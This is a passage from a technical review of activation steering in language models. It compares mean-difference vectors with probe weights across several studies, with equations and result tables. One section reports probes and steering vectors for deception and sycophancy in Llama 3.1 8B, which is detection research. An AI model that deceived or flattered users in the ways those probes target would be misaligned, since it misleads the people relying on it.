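Marks and Tegmark make a similar argument about features inside a language model. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction that isn't at right angles to the first. The second feature varies independently of whether a statement is true, so its average is the same among true and false statements. It therefore cancels out of the mean difference, which points along the truth direction.

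Logistic regression finds a different direction. The truth direction overlaps with the second feature's direction, so variation in the second feature also shifts an activation's score along the truth direction. If a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly, training converges to the one with the widest margin, which is tilted to reduce this interference.

Suppose the truth direction and the direction of a second feature are 60 degrees apart, the second feature varies widely, and nothing else varies. The boundary with the widest margin then runs parallel to the second feature's direction, and the probe weights point 30 degrees away from the truth direction. One unit along these weights equals 1.15 units of the truth feature minus 0.58 units of the second feature, so steering with the probe would add truth but also remove some of an unrelated feature.

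How much that removal matters depends on how the later layers read the second feature. If a layer takes the dot product of the activation with the second feature's direction, a shift along the probe weights won't change the result, because the probe weights are at right angles to that direction. A shift along the truth direction will, because the truth direction overlaps with it. For a layer whose weights cancel out the truth feature, the reverse is true. Which kind of layer a model has can't be determined from the geometry of the activations.

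To classify new statements from the training dataset, Marks and Tegmark multiply the mean difference by the inverse covariance. For other datasets they use the plain mean difference, because a correction that suits the interference in one dataset may not suit another. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, the plain mean difference classified statements from other datasets about as accurately as logistic regression did, but in the 7B model it was less accurate.

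### The directions in between

The mean difference and the discriminant are the two ends of a continuous family:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ controls how much the covariance matters. To see how this works, rotate the axes so that the activations within a class are uncorrelated. If the variance along one of these axes is $e$ and the mean difference has a component $m$ there, then $w_\lambda$ has the component $m/(e + \lambda)$, up to overall scale. With $\lambda = 0$, each component is divided by its own variance, which gives the discriminant. With a huge $\lambda$, all components are divided by nearly the same number, which leaves the mean difference. In the two-number example, the family looks like this:

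| $\lambda$ | Direction | AUROC | Unit step in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (1, −0.8) | 0.99 | 2.2 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 1.7 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the direction keeps most of the gain in AUROC and moves the second number half as much for each unit it moves the first.

With real activations, some $\lambda$ is usually necessary, because researchers often have fewer labelled texts than an activation has numbers. Activations from the same class then don't vary along many directions, and $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, $w_\lambda$ approaches the part of the mean difference that lies in those directions. Sadeghi and Becker point out that this is no longer the Fisher discriminant. It separates the training texts perfectly, but only because the sample is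 too small to show how activations vary in those directions.

The right size of $\lambda$ also depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker measure it in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. $\tau$ was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so a $\lambda$ of 1 would give nearly the mean difference in Llama and almost no regularisation in Gemma.

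For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best probes were at or near $\lambda = \tau$. Moving from there to the mean difference lowered the AUROC from 0.96–0.98 to 0.60–0.89. At the probe end, the cosine with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46, similar to the reasoning tasks. The mean difference was a much worse classifier here than in Marks and Tegmark's larger models. One likely reason is that Marks and Tegmark wrote short statements from fixed templates, while TruthfulQA answers and Yelp reviews vary in many ways unrelated to the label.

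### Why unregularised probes favour quiet directions

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) examines how $\lambda$ affects a probe's usefulness for steering. The probes predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, and training minimises the squared prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weights. This is ridge regression, which becomes ordinary least squares when $\lambda = 0$. If the target is a label of 0 or 1, ridge regression gives the same family of directions as above, apart from the scale of $\lambda$.

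They again rotate the axes so that activations along different axes are uncorrelated, this time over the whole dataset. The problem then splits into a separate one for each axis $v$, and the best weight is

$$w_v = \frac{\text{cov}_v}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n} .$$

Here $\text{cov}_v$ is the covariance between the target and the activation's coordinate along $v$, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of that coordinate, and $n$ is the number of examples.

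Take an axis that has no relation to the target. In a finite sample its covariance won't be exactly zero, and its typical size is $\sigma_v \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target. Least squares divides this by $\sigma_v^2$, which gives a weight of about

$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_v \sqrt{n}} .$$

The less the activations vary along the axis, the larger the weight. With 8,000 examples and a target variance of 1, an axis unrelated to the target typically gets a weight of about 0.011 if its standard deviation is 1. If its standard deviation is 0.01, it gets a weight of about 1.1, although it is no more informative about the target. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the second weight falls to about 0.00009.

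Least squares inflates a small but real covariance in the same way. In ridge regression, the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target as $\lambda$ grows, so an axis with a large variance but no relation to the target gets no weight. For a label of 0 or 1, those covariances are a multiple of the mean difference.

Emneby and colleagues first tested this on a small transformer trained to predict sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, the network must track how probable each state is given the tokens so far. The correct output for any set of these probabilities can be calculated exactly, so the researchers could shift the activations towards new probabilities and check whether the predictions changed correctly.

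The least-squares probe predicted the probabilities from the activations with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, compared with 0.004 for the ridge probe. But using it to shift the activations had virtually no effect on the output. The mean squared error after intervention was 0.21 with least squares and 0.002 with ridge. A single direction along which the activations barely varied accounted for 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight.

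The researchers fitted these probes on every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, so sampling noise can't explain the result. When they trained probes on some of the sequences and tested them on the rest, the least-squares probe still predicted the probabilities about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe. Intervening with it still had no effect, so high accuracy on new examples doesn't guarantee that a direction can control anything.

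The second test used Llama 2 7B and 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The probe read the person's year of birth from the residual stream at the end of the name, in layer 8. The researchers then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the same component from another person's activation. If the model uses this direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move towards the second person's decade of birth.

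They compared the probes with a direction found by distributed alignment search, which directly optimises the outcome of the swap, regardless of how well the direction predicts the year. "Intervention loss" is the mean squared distance, in decades, between the model's prediction after the swap and the second person's actual decade.

| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to intervention-trained direction |
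|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Without any intervention, the loss is 13.7, a typical error of 3.7 decades. Steering along the ridge direction reduced the typical error to 2.7 decades, and steering along the intervention-trained direction reduced it to 2.5, so even the best direction gave only partial control. The ridge direction performed nearly as well as the intervention-trained one, although its weights came from prediction alone. It also largely avoided the direction of greatest variance, along which activations varied about 6,700 times as much as along the ridge direction.

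Two further checks support the explanation. For 3,976 of the 4,096 axes, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero, about what sampling noise would produce. A search of the 100 axes with the largest least-squares weights also found no combination that would change the predicted decade.

Testing the probes on held-out prompts would have revealed the problem on Llama, though not on the small transformer. With a fifth of the prompts held out, the least-squares probe's loss was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. Choosing $\lambda$ by held-out accuracy would probably have ruled out plain least squares on Llama.

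The swap also differs from ordinary steering. Activations hardly vary along the least-squares direction, so exchanging two people's values moves the activation by only about 0.2, compared with about 2.8 along the ridge direction. The result shows that shifts of a natural size along the least-squares direction have no effect. Steering usually adds a vector of a chosen length, which could move the activation far outside its usual range along this direction.

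The evidence for ridge is also limited. Emneby and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by intervention loss on the same data they used to report that loss, so their ridge results are the best of about a dozen candidates. They tested only one large model, and their theory covers probes that predict numbers, whereas most probes in practice are logistic. They also don't prove that ridge finds the directions a model uses, only that least squares is prone to this failure.

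### Centring, and what the mean difference picks up

The activations of a language model aren't scattered evenly around zero. They share an offset, so the average activation over ordinary text is itself a long vector. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation from a set of texts with some property as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i ,$$

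where $f$ is the direction of the property, $b$ the shared offset and $v_i$ whatever is particular to that text. Averaging over many texts removes the $v_i$ and leaves $\alpha f + b$, where $\alpha$ is the average of the $\alpha_i$. A researcher who steers with this average also adds the offset, which has nothing to do with the property. Mean-centring removes it by subtracting the average activation over general text.

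The researchers averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then found the tokens each average most resembled. Without centring, all three genres gave the same top five tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "magical", science fiction gave "interstellar", and sports gave "victorious".

Jorgensen and colleagues made vectors for six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and added them at layer 15 of GPT-J 6B. The model's average accuracy was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Centring didn't help at every layer, though, and they found no sign that it helped more where the offset was larger.

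The difference between two class averages is the same whether or not the data are centred, because the offset is in both averages and cancels out. A probe needs either centred data or a bias, which is a constant added to the score. Without one of these, training has to use the weights to balance the offset, which can turn them away from the direction that separates the classes.

Centring removes only what all the texts have in common. If the texts with the property also differ from the others in topic, the mean difference includes the topic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests this with ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. It uses two datasets, one with a natural mix of topics and one in which about 90% of the examples come from a single group of topics. Each steering vector is the concept's average activation minus the average over all classes.

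With the skewed dataset, the vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction by hand raised the score to 0.583. The paper's method, which needs no topic labels, keeps only the part of the vector that lies in directions where the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other classes. The resulting vector scored 0.543 and had a cosine of 0.07 with the topic direction. Few real datasets are this lopsided, but smaller imbalances in topic, length or style enter the mean difference in the same way, in proportion to their size.

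## Which of the two directions steers better

Li and colleagues' results on LLaMA-7B did not settle which direction steers better, because the mean difference made the model more truthful than the probe weights did but also disturbed it more. Most later experiments favour the mean difference. They vary in how fairly they compare the two directions, especially in whether they steer equally strongly along both.

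### Early evidence for the mean difference

Marks and Tegmark tried to make Llama 2 13B and 70B treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Their prompt contained two statements about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and a third for the model to label. To choose where to intervene, they swapped single activations between prompts with true and false statements and checked which swaps changed the answer. The influential activations were at the tokens that made the statement true or false, at the end of the statement and the punctuation after it, and at the final position. They intervened at the end of the statement and the punctuation after it, adding a truth direction to the activations when the statement was false and subtracting it when the statement was true.

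Their measure is the normalised indirect effect. Let $D$ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of statements. For false statements, the effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}} .$$

An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model calls false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. If $D$ is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, steering that raises $D$ for false statements to 0 has an effect of 0.5.

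With directions computed from statements about cities, the mean difference had an effect of 0.77 on false statements and 0.90 on true ones in the 13B model, against 0.13 and 0.19 for the weights of a logistic probe. The gap was much smaller in the 70B model, where the mean difference was slightly ahead on false statements (0.58 against 0.55) and behind on true ones (0.89 against 0.99). The mean difference had the larger average effect across both kinds of statement in seven of eight combinations of model and training data. The two directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy doesn't explain why their effects differ.

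The size of the shift might explain part of it. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own score, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For the mean difference, the result is simply $\Delta\mu$. For probe weights $w$, it is

$$\frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w ,$$

which is shorter than $\Delta\mu$ by a factor equal to the cosine between the two directions. At a cosine of 0.3, the median for Mehrafarin and Konstas's Llama probes, the probe's shift would be less than a third as long. Scaling by the probe's score therefore favours the mean difference.

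A large effect also doesn't prove that a vector represents truth. Marks and Tegmark computed one mean difference between texts with likely and unlikely last words, none of which made factual claims. In the 13B model, this vector had an effect of 0.70 on false statements, nearly as much as the direction computed from statements about cities. True statements about Spanish words tend to be more probable than false ones, so the vector may have made the false statements seem likely rather than true.

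Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used a different intervention. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it mentions "Bob". In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They then reflected the activations:

$$h' = h - 2\,\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\, w ,$$

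where $\mu$ is the average activation and $w$ a direction of length 1. An activation 3 units above the average along $w$ ends up 3 units below it, and everything at right angles to $w$ stays the same. Reflecting along the mean difference changed the models' answers much more than reflecting along the weights of a logistic probe or the Fisher discriminant. In early layers, the effects were erratic for all directions.

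Reflection doesn't equalise the size of the push either. It moves an activation by twice its distance from the average. Activations usually vary more along the mean difference than along probe weights, because training a probe turns its weights away from high-variance directions.

There is also a theoretical argument for the mean difference. Mallen and colleagues cite a proof by their co-author Nora Belrose that the mean difference has a positive dot product with every direction that discriminates between the classes. Suppose a later layer measures the concept by taking the dot product of the activations with an unknown direction $u$, and the result is higher on average for texts that have the property. Then $u \cdot \mu_1 > u \cdot \mu_0$, so $u \cdot \Delta\mu$ is positive, and adding the mean difference raises the measurement for any such $u$.

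Probe weights have no such guarantee. In the earlier example with two numbers, the mean difference was (2, 0) and the discriminant pointed along (1, −0.8). If a later layer reads the concept along $u = (0.5, 1)$, adding the mean difference raises the reading by 1, but adding (1, −0.8) lowers it by 0.3. The probe would classify texts better but push the model the wrong way. The mean difference's guarantee covers only the sign of the change, applies only to layers that read the concept linearly, and doesn't limit what else the shift changes.

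### Comparing directions at equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker controlled for differences in steering strength by comparing directions at the same KL divergence on neutral text. They used the family of directions that runs from the discriminant to the mean difference, with 13 values of $\lambda$ between $\tau/1000$ and $1000\tau$ and the mean difference itself as the end point. They steered one layer, just before the middle, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They tried each direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its effect at the chosen divergence.

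A mild push along the mean difference set that fixed divergence, which was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 depending on the model and concept. This is about a hundredth or less of the divergence that ITI's mean difference caused in LLaMA-7B, so the results describe gentle steering. When Sadeghi and Becker read their curves again at a quarter to four times this divergence, the best steering direction was still at $3\tau$ or closer to the mean difference in every case.

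The truthfulness test measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one on TruthfulQA. The sentiment test added "Overall, the experience was" to the first 24 words of a Yelp review and measured the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

The best probes were at or near $\lambda = \tau$. The best steering directions were much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$ in all three models and for both concepts. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The "best intermediate" direction is the one that did best on half of the test data, and its score comes from the other half.

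| Concept | Model | $\lambda = \tau$, original texts | $\lambda = \tau$, matched texts | Best intermediate, original texts | Best intermediate, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
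| | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With the original texts, the best probe for truthfulness steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference, and no intermediate direction was clearly better. For sentiment, the best probe, which was at $3\tau$ in Llama and Qwen, steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better.

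Much of this advantage arose because the sentiment directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts had only 24 words and the added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the intermediate direction lost its advantage in Llama and Gemma and kept about half of it in Qwen. The effect of the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ fell to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's effect, so the sentiment results now looked much like the truthfulness results.

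Gemma is the exception for truthfulness. The matched prompts left out an instruction to answer literally and only when certain. Without that instruction, the effect of Gemma's mean difference dropped from 0.56 to 0.19, and even the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered better. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

The effects were moderate in absolute terms. Steering along the mean difference typically multiplied the odds of the true answer over the best false one by 1.4 in Llama and about 1.8 in Qwen and Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker measured this margin, not the share of questions answered correctly, so some of the gain may not have changed any answers.

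### Why the probe end steers weakly

A simple calculation predicts most of this pattern. Suppose that only the part of a push that points along the mean difference changes the behaviour. The effect of another direction, relative to the mean difference, is then

$$\frac{\text{strength allowed for } w_\lambda}{\text{strength allowed for } \Delta\mu} \times \cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu) .$$

At $\lambda = \tau$, where the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46, the probe direction reached the same KL divergence as the mean difference at only 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength. This extra strength is too small to make up for the weak alignment. With a cosine of 0.25 and a push 1.3 times as strong, the predicted effect is about a third of the mean difference's. Most of the push along the probe direction therefore disturbs the model without changing the intended behaviour.

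Across all the directions, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was at least 0.91 for every model and concept. The formula underestimated the effects of the intermediate directions for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so some of the push at right angles to the mean difference must have helped. It also underestimated nearly every effect in Gemma.

Gemma's mean difference barely separated the classes, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but with the original texts it steered about as strongly as in the other two models. According to Sadeghi and Becker, much of its length lies along directions that help with neither detection nor steering. If activations vary widely along those directions within each class, that variation hides the difference between the classes in the scores. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so the useful part still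 reaches the later layers. A low AUROC is therefore not a reason to rule out a steering vector.

The gap between the best steering and probing directions persisted at other layers. In a coarser search over ten layers per model, the best steering directions lay further towards the mean difference than the best probes in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. Sadeghi and Becker also found the gap when they rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, in the four cases where rotation could produce the same KL divergence.

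They then transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own mean difference, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison favors probes because AUROC changes little near its maximum. On a scale without that ceiling, probes kept the larger share in 9 of the 12 cases.

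### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also tried steering models to decline questions they would get wrong. They asked each model 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each question, the model gave its most probable answer and five randomly sampled ones. The steering vector was the average activation on questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the average on questions with at least one. Since the models declined most of the questions in the first group, the vector mainly separates questions they decline from questions they get right.

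An error counts as uncertain if no answer was correct and the model gave its most common answer in at most two of the five samples. It counts as confident if the model gave that answer at least four times. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of questions the model declined, again at equal KL divergence.

| Model | Uncertain errors, mean difference | Uncertain errors, probe | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors, mean difference | Correct answers, mean difference |
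|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 32 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen | 30 | 28 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma | 18 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The mean difference clearly beat the probe only in Llama. In the other two models, the choice between them hardly mattered for this concept.

Steering worked mostly on answers that the model gave inconsistently without steering. Even a random direction, applied at greater strength, made models decline far more uncertain errors than confident ones. Steering barely changed the confident errors, which a user who asks several times is least likely to notice. In Llama, these errors began to change only at a strength that also made the model decline another third of the questions it had answered correctly.

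Steering also retrieved few facts. When a model had answered a question wrongly but had given the correct answer in at least one sample, steering corrected the answer 11% of the time in Llama and 3% in the other two models, while a random direction corrected 6% to 9%. Each model had only 33 to 71 such questions.

A probe can still help by deciding which questions to steer. When Sadeghi and Becker steered only the questions that their probe flagged, Llama declined 29 points more of its uncertain errors and 2.5 points more of its correct answers. When they steered every question, but gently enough that Llama declined no more correct answers than before, it declined 25 points more of its uncertain errors. In Qwen, the increase in declined errors was 25 points with the probe and 12 without it, and in Gemma it was 17 and 15.

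### A reversal for sycophancy

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared directions for deception, sycophancy and awareness that a situation is high-stakes in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes differed in how they combined the tokens of a text. Some averaged over them, some used only the last one, and some, called attention probes, learned how much weight to give each token.

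The researchers steered with three directions: the mean difference and the logistic probe weights, both computed by averaging over tokens, and the attention probe weights. Their main measure adapts the normalised indirect effect. The model reads a transcript and answers a question about it, such as whether the assistant was deceptive, while the researchers steer only the transcript's tokens. An effect of 1 means that steering makes the model answer for transcripts without the behaviour as it would for transcripts with it. The table gives results on test data from a different source or subject than the training data, with steering effects at the highest strength, 2.

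| Behaviour | Measure | Mean difference | Logistic weights | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (role-play) | AUROC | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| | Steering effect | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes | AUROC | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| | Steering effect | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| | Steering effect | 0.40 | within 0.07 of zero | 0.77 |

For deception and high stakes, logistic weights detected best and the mean difference steered best. For sycophancy, the attention probe steered best, and a mean difference computed from only the last token detected best, with an AUROC of 0.88.

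Bajwa and Poesio think the reversal comes partly from their data. The sycophantic and candid replies follow the same template and differ mainly in the final answer, as in "I think 18 − 12 = 5" and "I think 18 − 12 = 6". Averaging over all tokens dilutes that difference, while the attention probe can learn to focus on the answer. They never steered with the last-token mean difference, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have beaten the attention probe.

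The reversal also disappears if one compares only the two directions that average over tokens. Of these, the logistic weights were slightly better at detecting sycophancy and had almost no effect when used for steering. The mean difference had an erratic effect, which was 0.22 at a strength of 0.5, −0.92 at a strength of 1 and 0.40 at a strength of 2. At a strength of 2, the text also received the lowest possible coherence grade.

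Bajwa and Poesio scaled their directions in the same way as Marks and Tegmark, so they too probably moved activations a shorter distance along the logistic weights than along the mean difference. They also chose layers by how well the mean difference performed, which they acknowledge as a mild bias in its favour.

Their results also show that a change in the model's judgement may be a poor guide to its behaviour. They had another language model grade steered replies from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence. On the high-stakes test in the table, the mean difference moved the model's judgement by more than the full gap between the classes, but the grade for treating the situation as serious rose only from 1.7 to 2.4. Coherence fell from 6.2 to 3.9. On test data more like the training data, the behaviour grade rose more, from 4.1 to 7.5. For sycophancy, the mean difference at a strength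 of 1 raised the behaviour grade from 1.0 to 9.4 and halved the coherence grade, while the model's own judgement moved the opposite way. Each grade is an average over only 24 replies, and the researchers didn't check these grades against human ones.

### The best layer for reading is not the best for steering

Bajwa and Poesio found that detection worked best at layer 12 for deception, 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy. Steering worked best at layers 11 to 15 for deception and layers 6 to 10 for the other two. Deception was detected almost equally well at every layer from 11 to 20, with an AUROC of at least 0.996, so the exact best layer means little. For the other two behaviours, the best detection layer came nine or ten layers after the end of the best steering block.

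The test itself may favour early layers. It steers activations on the transcript but reads the answer at a later token, so attention heads above the steered layers have to carry the change to that token. Steering at later layers leaves fewer layers to do this.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap for truthfulness with a different test. Between layers 14 and 28 of Llama, the best probe's AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, but the effect of steering along the mean difference fell from 0.33 to 0.01, even though they allowed nearly five times the KL divergence at layer 28. Sentiment steering showed no such drop. Its test measures the probability of words like "great" as the next token, and a late shift can probably raise that directly. A user who picks the steering layer by probe accuracy may therefore pick one where the information is still readable but changing it no longer affects the answer.

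### How good the better direction is

The evidence favors the mean difference over probe weights as the default, because it usually has the larger intended effect, even when the two are compared at equal KL divergence on neutral text. There are exceptions, such as Gemma without the instruction, so it is worth also testing a few directions between the two. A direction that steers better than probe weights may still be a poor way to control a model.

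Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) show how large that difference can be in *AxBench*. They computed both directions for 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 144 examples per concept. The two directions detected the concepts almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.942 for the mean difference and 0.940 for the probe. To measure steering, they had a language model grade the replies for concept, relevance and fluency, and combined the grades into the same 0-to-2 harmonic mean that Yang and colleagues use. For each concept and direction, they chose the best of 14 steering strengths on a separate set of instructions, so the probe wasn't at a disadvantage from being applied too weakly.

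| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Probe weights | 0.098 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 |
| Vector trained for both detection and steering | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.894 |

Steering with the mean difference scored more than twice as high as steering with the probe weights, but about a quarter as high as asking for the concept in the prompt. Adding a single vector can work considerably better than adding either direction if training also takes the model's output into account, as the trained vector's results show.

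Stronger steering made the replies less relevant to the instruction with every method Wu and colleagues tested. In the earlier of the two layers, the concept also started to fade from the replies beyond a certain strength, so steering harder couldn't make up for a weak direction.

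## How much performance steering costs, and in which models

The AxBench score combines steering's intended effect and its damage in one number, so we can't tell from it how much of the mean difference's shortfall against prompting comes from weak steering and how much from replies that steering made irrelevant or unreadable. Experiments that measure effect and damage separately usually find some damage, but the amount varies widely between models, from nothing measurable to a loss of 16 points on MMLU.

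### Twenty-three methods on two models

Yang and colleagues built a test suite called SteerScope and used it to test 23 methods, including the mean difference, probe weights, prompting and fine-tuning. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of 500 concepts, another language model wrote 72 pairs of replies, one expressing the concept and one avoiding it.

SteerScope has 15 measures. One is the grade for how clearly a reply expresses the concept, and eleven cover side effects:

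- grades for relevance and fluency
- accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA, a set of language-understanding tasks and easy mathematics problems
- obedience to instructions that a program can check
- two measures of social bias
- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters.

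The table shows results for English instructions and 50 of the concepts. Each method runs at the strength with the best combined grade for concept, relevance and fluency. Grades range from 0 to 2, and each figure is the change from the unsteered model.

| Method | 2B: concept gained | 2B: relevance lost | 2B: fluency lost | 9B: concept gained | 9B: relevance lost | 9B: fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
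| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Probe weights | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean difference, shuffled labels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

On the 2B model, steering along the mean difference lowered relevance by nearly as much as it raised concept expression, and lowered fluency by about the same amount. The combined loss was 1.7 points for every point gained, compared with 2.1 for the probe weights. On the 9B model, the figures were 1.1 and 1.3. Prompting lost only about 0.1 points per point gained on either model. The probe weights lowered relevance and fluency less in total than the mean difference did, but they also raised concept expression much less. On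 the 9B model, they scored best at the highest strength tested, so a higher strength might have scored better.

A model that has to work an unrelated concept into a recipe has less room for the recipe, so some loss of relevance comes with the task. But prompting involves the same task and reduces relevance much less, so most of the loss from steering with the mean difference must have another cause. The wording of the prompt also matters. A language model wrote the prompts in the table for each concept. A fixed instruction to mention the concept, whether or not it makes sense, gained 1.45 on the 9B model but lost 0.51 in relevance.

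Fine-tuning also reduces relevance. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of extra weights, reduced it slightly more than the mean difference did on the 2B model and less on the 9B model, and its outputs expressed the concept much more clearly on both. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, reduced relevance the most of any method in the table. Because it takes so much compute, Yang and colleagues tried it on only 20 concepts, and its figures here come from 13 to 15 of them.

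The vector with shuffled labels had almost no effect, good or bad. This control is less informative than it looks, because Yang and colleagues chose the vector's steering strength in the same way as for the other methods. A vector that can't express the concept tends to get its best combined grade at a strength that barely affects the model.

### Can any steering method beat a prompt?

Some of the more elaborate steering methods express concepts more clearly than prompting does. One of them, A-PSR, trains a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength for each token. In the same test, it gained 1.31 in concept expression and lost 0.48 in relevance on the 2B model, and gained 1.41 and lost 0.20 on the 9B model.

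Yang and colleagues rescaled the eleven side effects to a common range and averaged them. A-PSR's average loss was 11% of the range on the 2B model and 12% on the 9B model. Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more clearly than prompting also had a larger average side effect. This average generally grew with the steering strength and the intended effect.

An average like this depends on how much weight each side effect gets, and a user may care much more about mathematics than about social bias. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no method did so in over 99.8% of draws on either model. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, that share fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. A user who cares about only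 a few measures could therefore find a steering method that beats prompting, but this would be unusual.

Methods that compute a direction directly from activations, such as the mean difference, generally had worse trade-offs than methods trained on the model's output. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because calculating a mean difference doesn't take into account how the vector will affect the text. Training a probe doesn't take this effect into account either.

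### The same vector in other languages

Yang and colleagues also tested each method on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish translations of the instructions, at the strength they had chosen for English. When they steered the 2B model along the mean difference, its output expressed the concept as strongly as in English (a gain of 0.31), but the losses more than doubled, to 0.61 in relevance and 0.58 in fluency. With the probe weights, the losses more than tripled, to 0.41 in relevance and 0.39 in fluency. With prompting, the relevance loss rose from 0.11 to 0.20, while the fluency loss stayed at about 0.02.

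The 9B model did better. With the mean difference, relevance loss rose from 0.38 to 0.67 and fluency loss from 0.14 to 0.20, but concept gain also grew. Someone who tunes a vector on English prompts and checks only that the intended effect carries over could miss most of this damage.

The mean difference also needs enough labelled texts. With only 24 per concept instead of 144, it improved the combined grade by 0.21 on the 9B model but by just 0.03 on the 2B model. Using a different set of 24 texts typically changed the 2B result by more than 0.03.

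The two models differed in relative steering depth as well as size, so these results don't show that larger models tolerate steering better. The experiment steered both at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model and only 48% of the way through the 9B model. Researchers who search for the best layer usually find it near the middle, so the 2B model may have done worse only because the shift came too late. A search over layers might have reduced the losses on both models.

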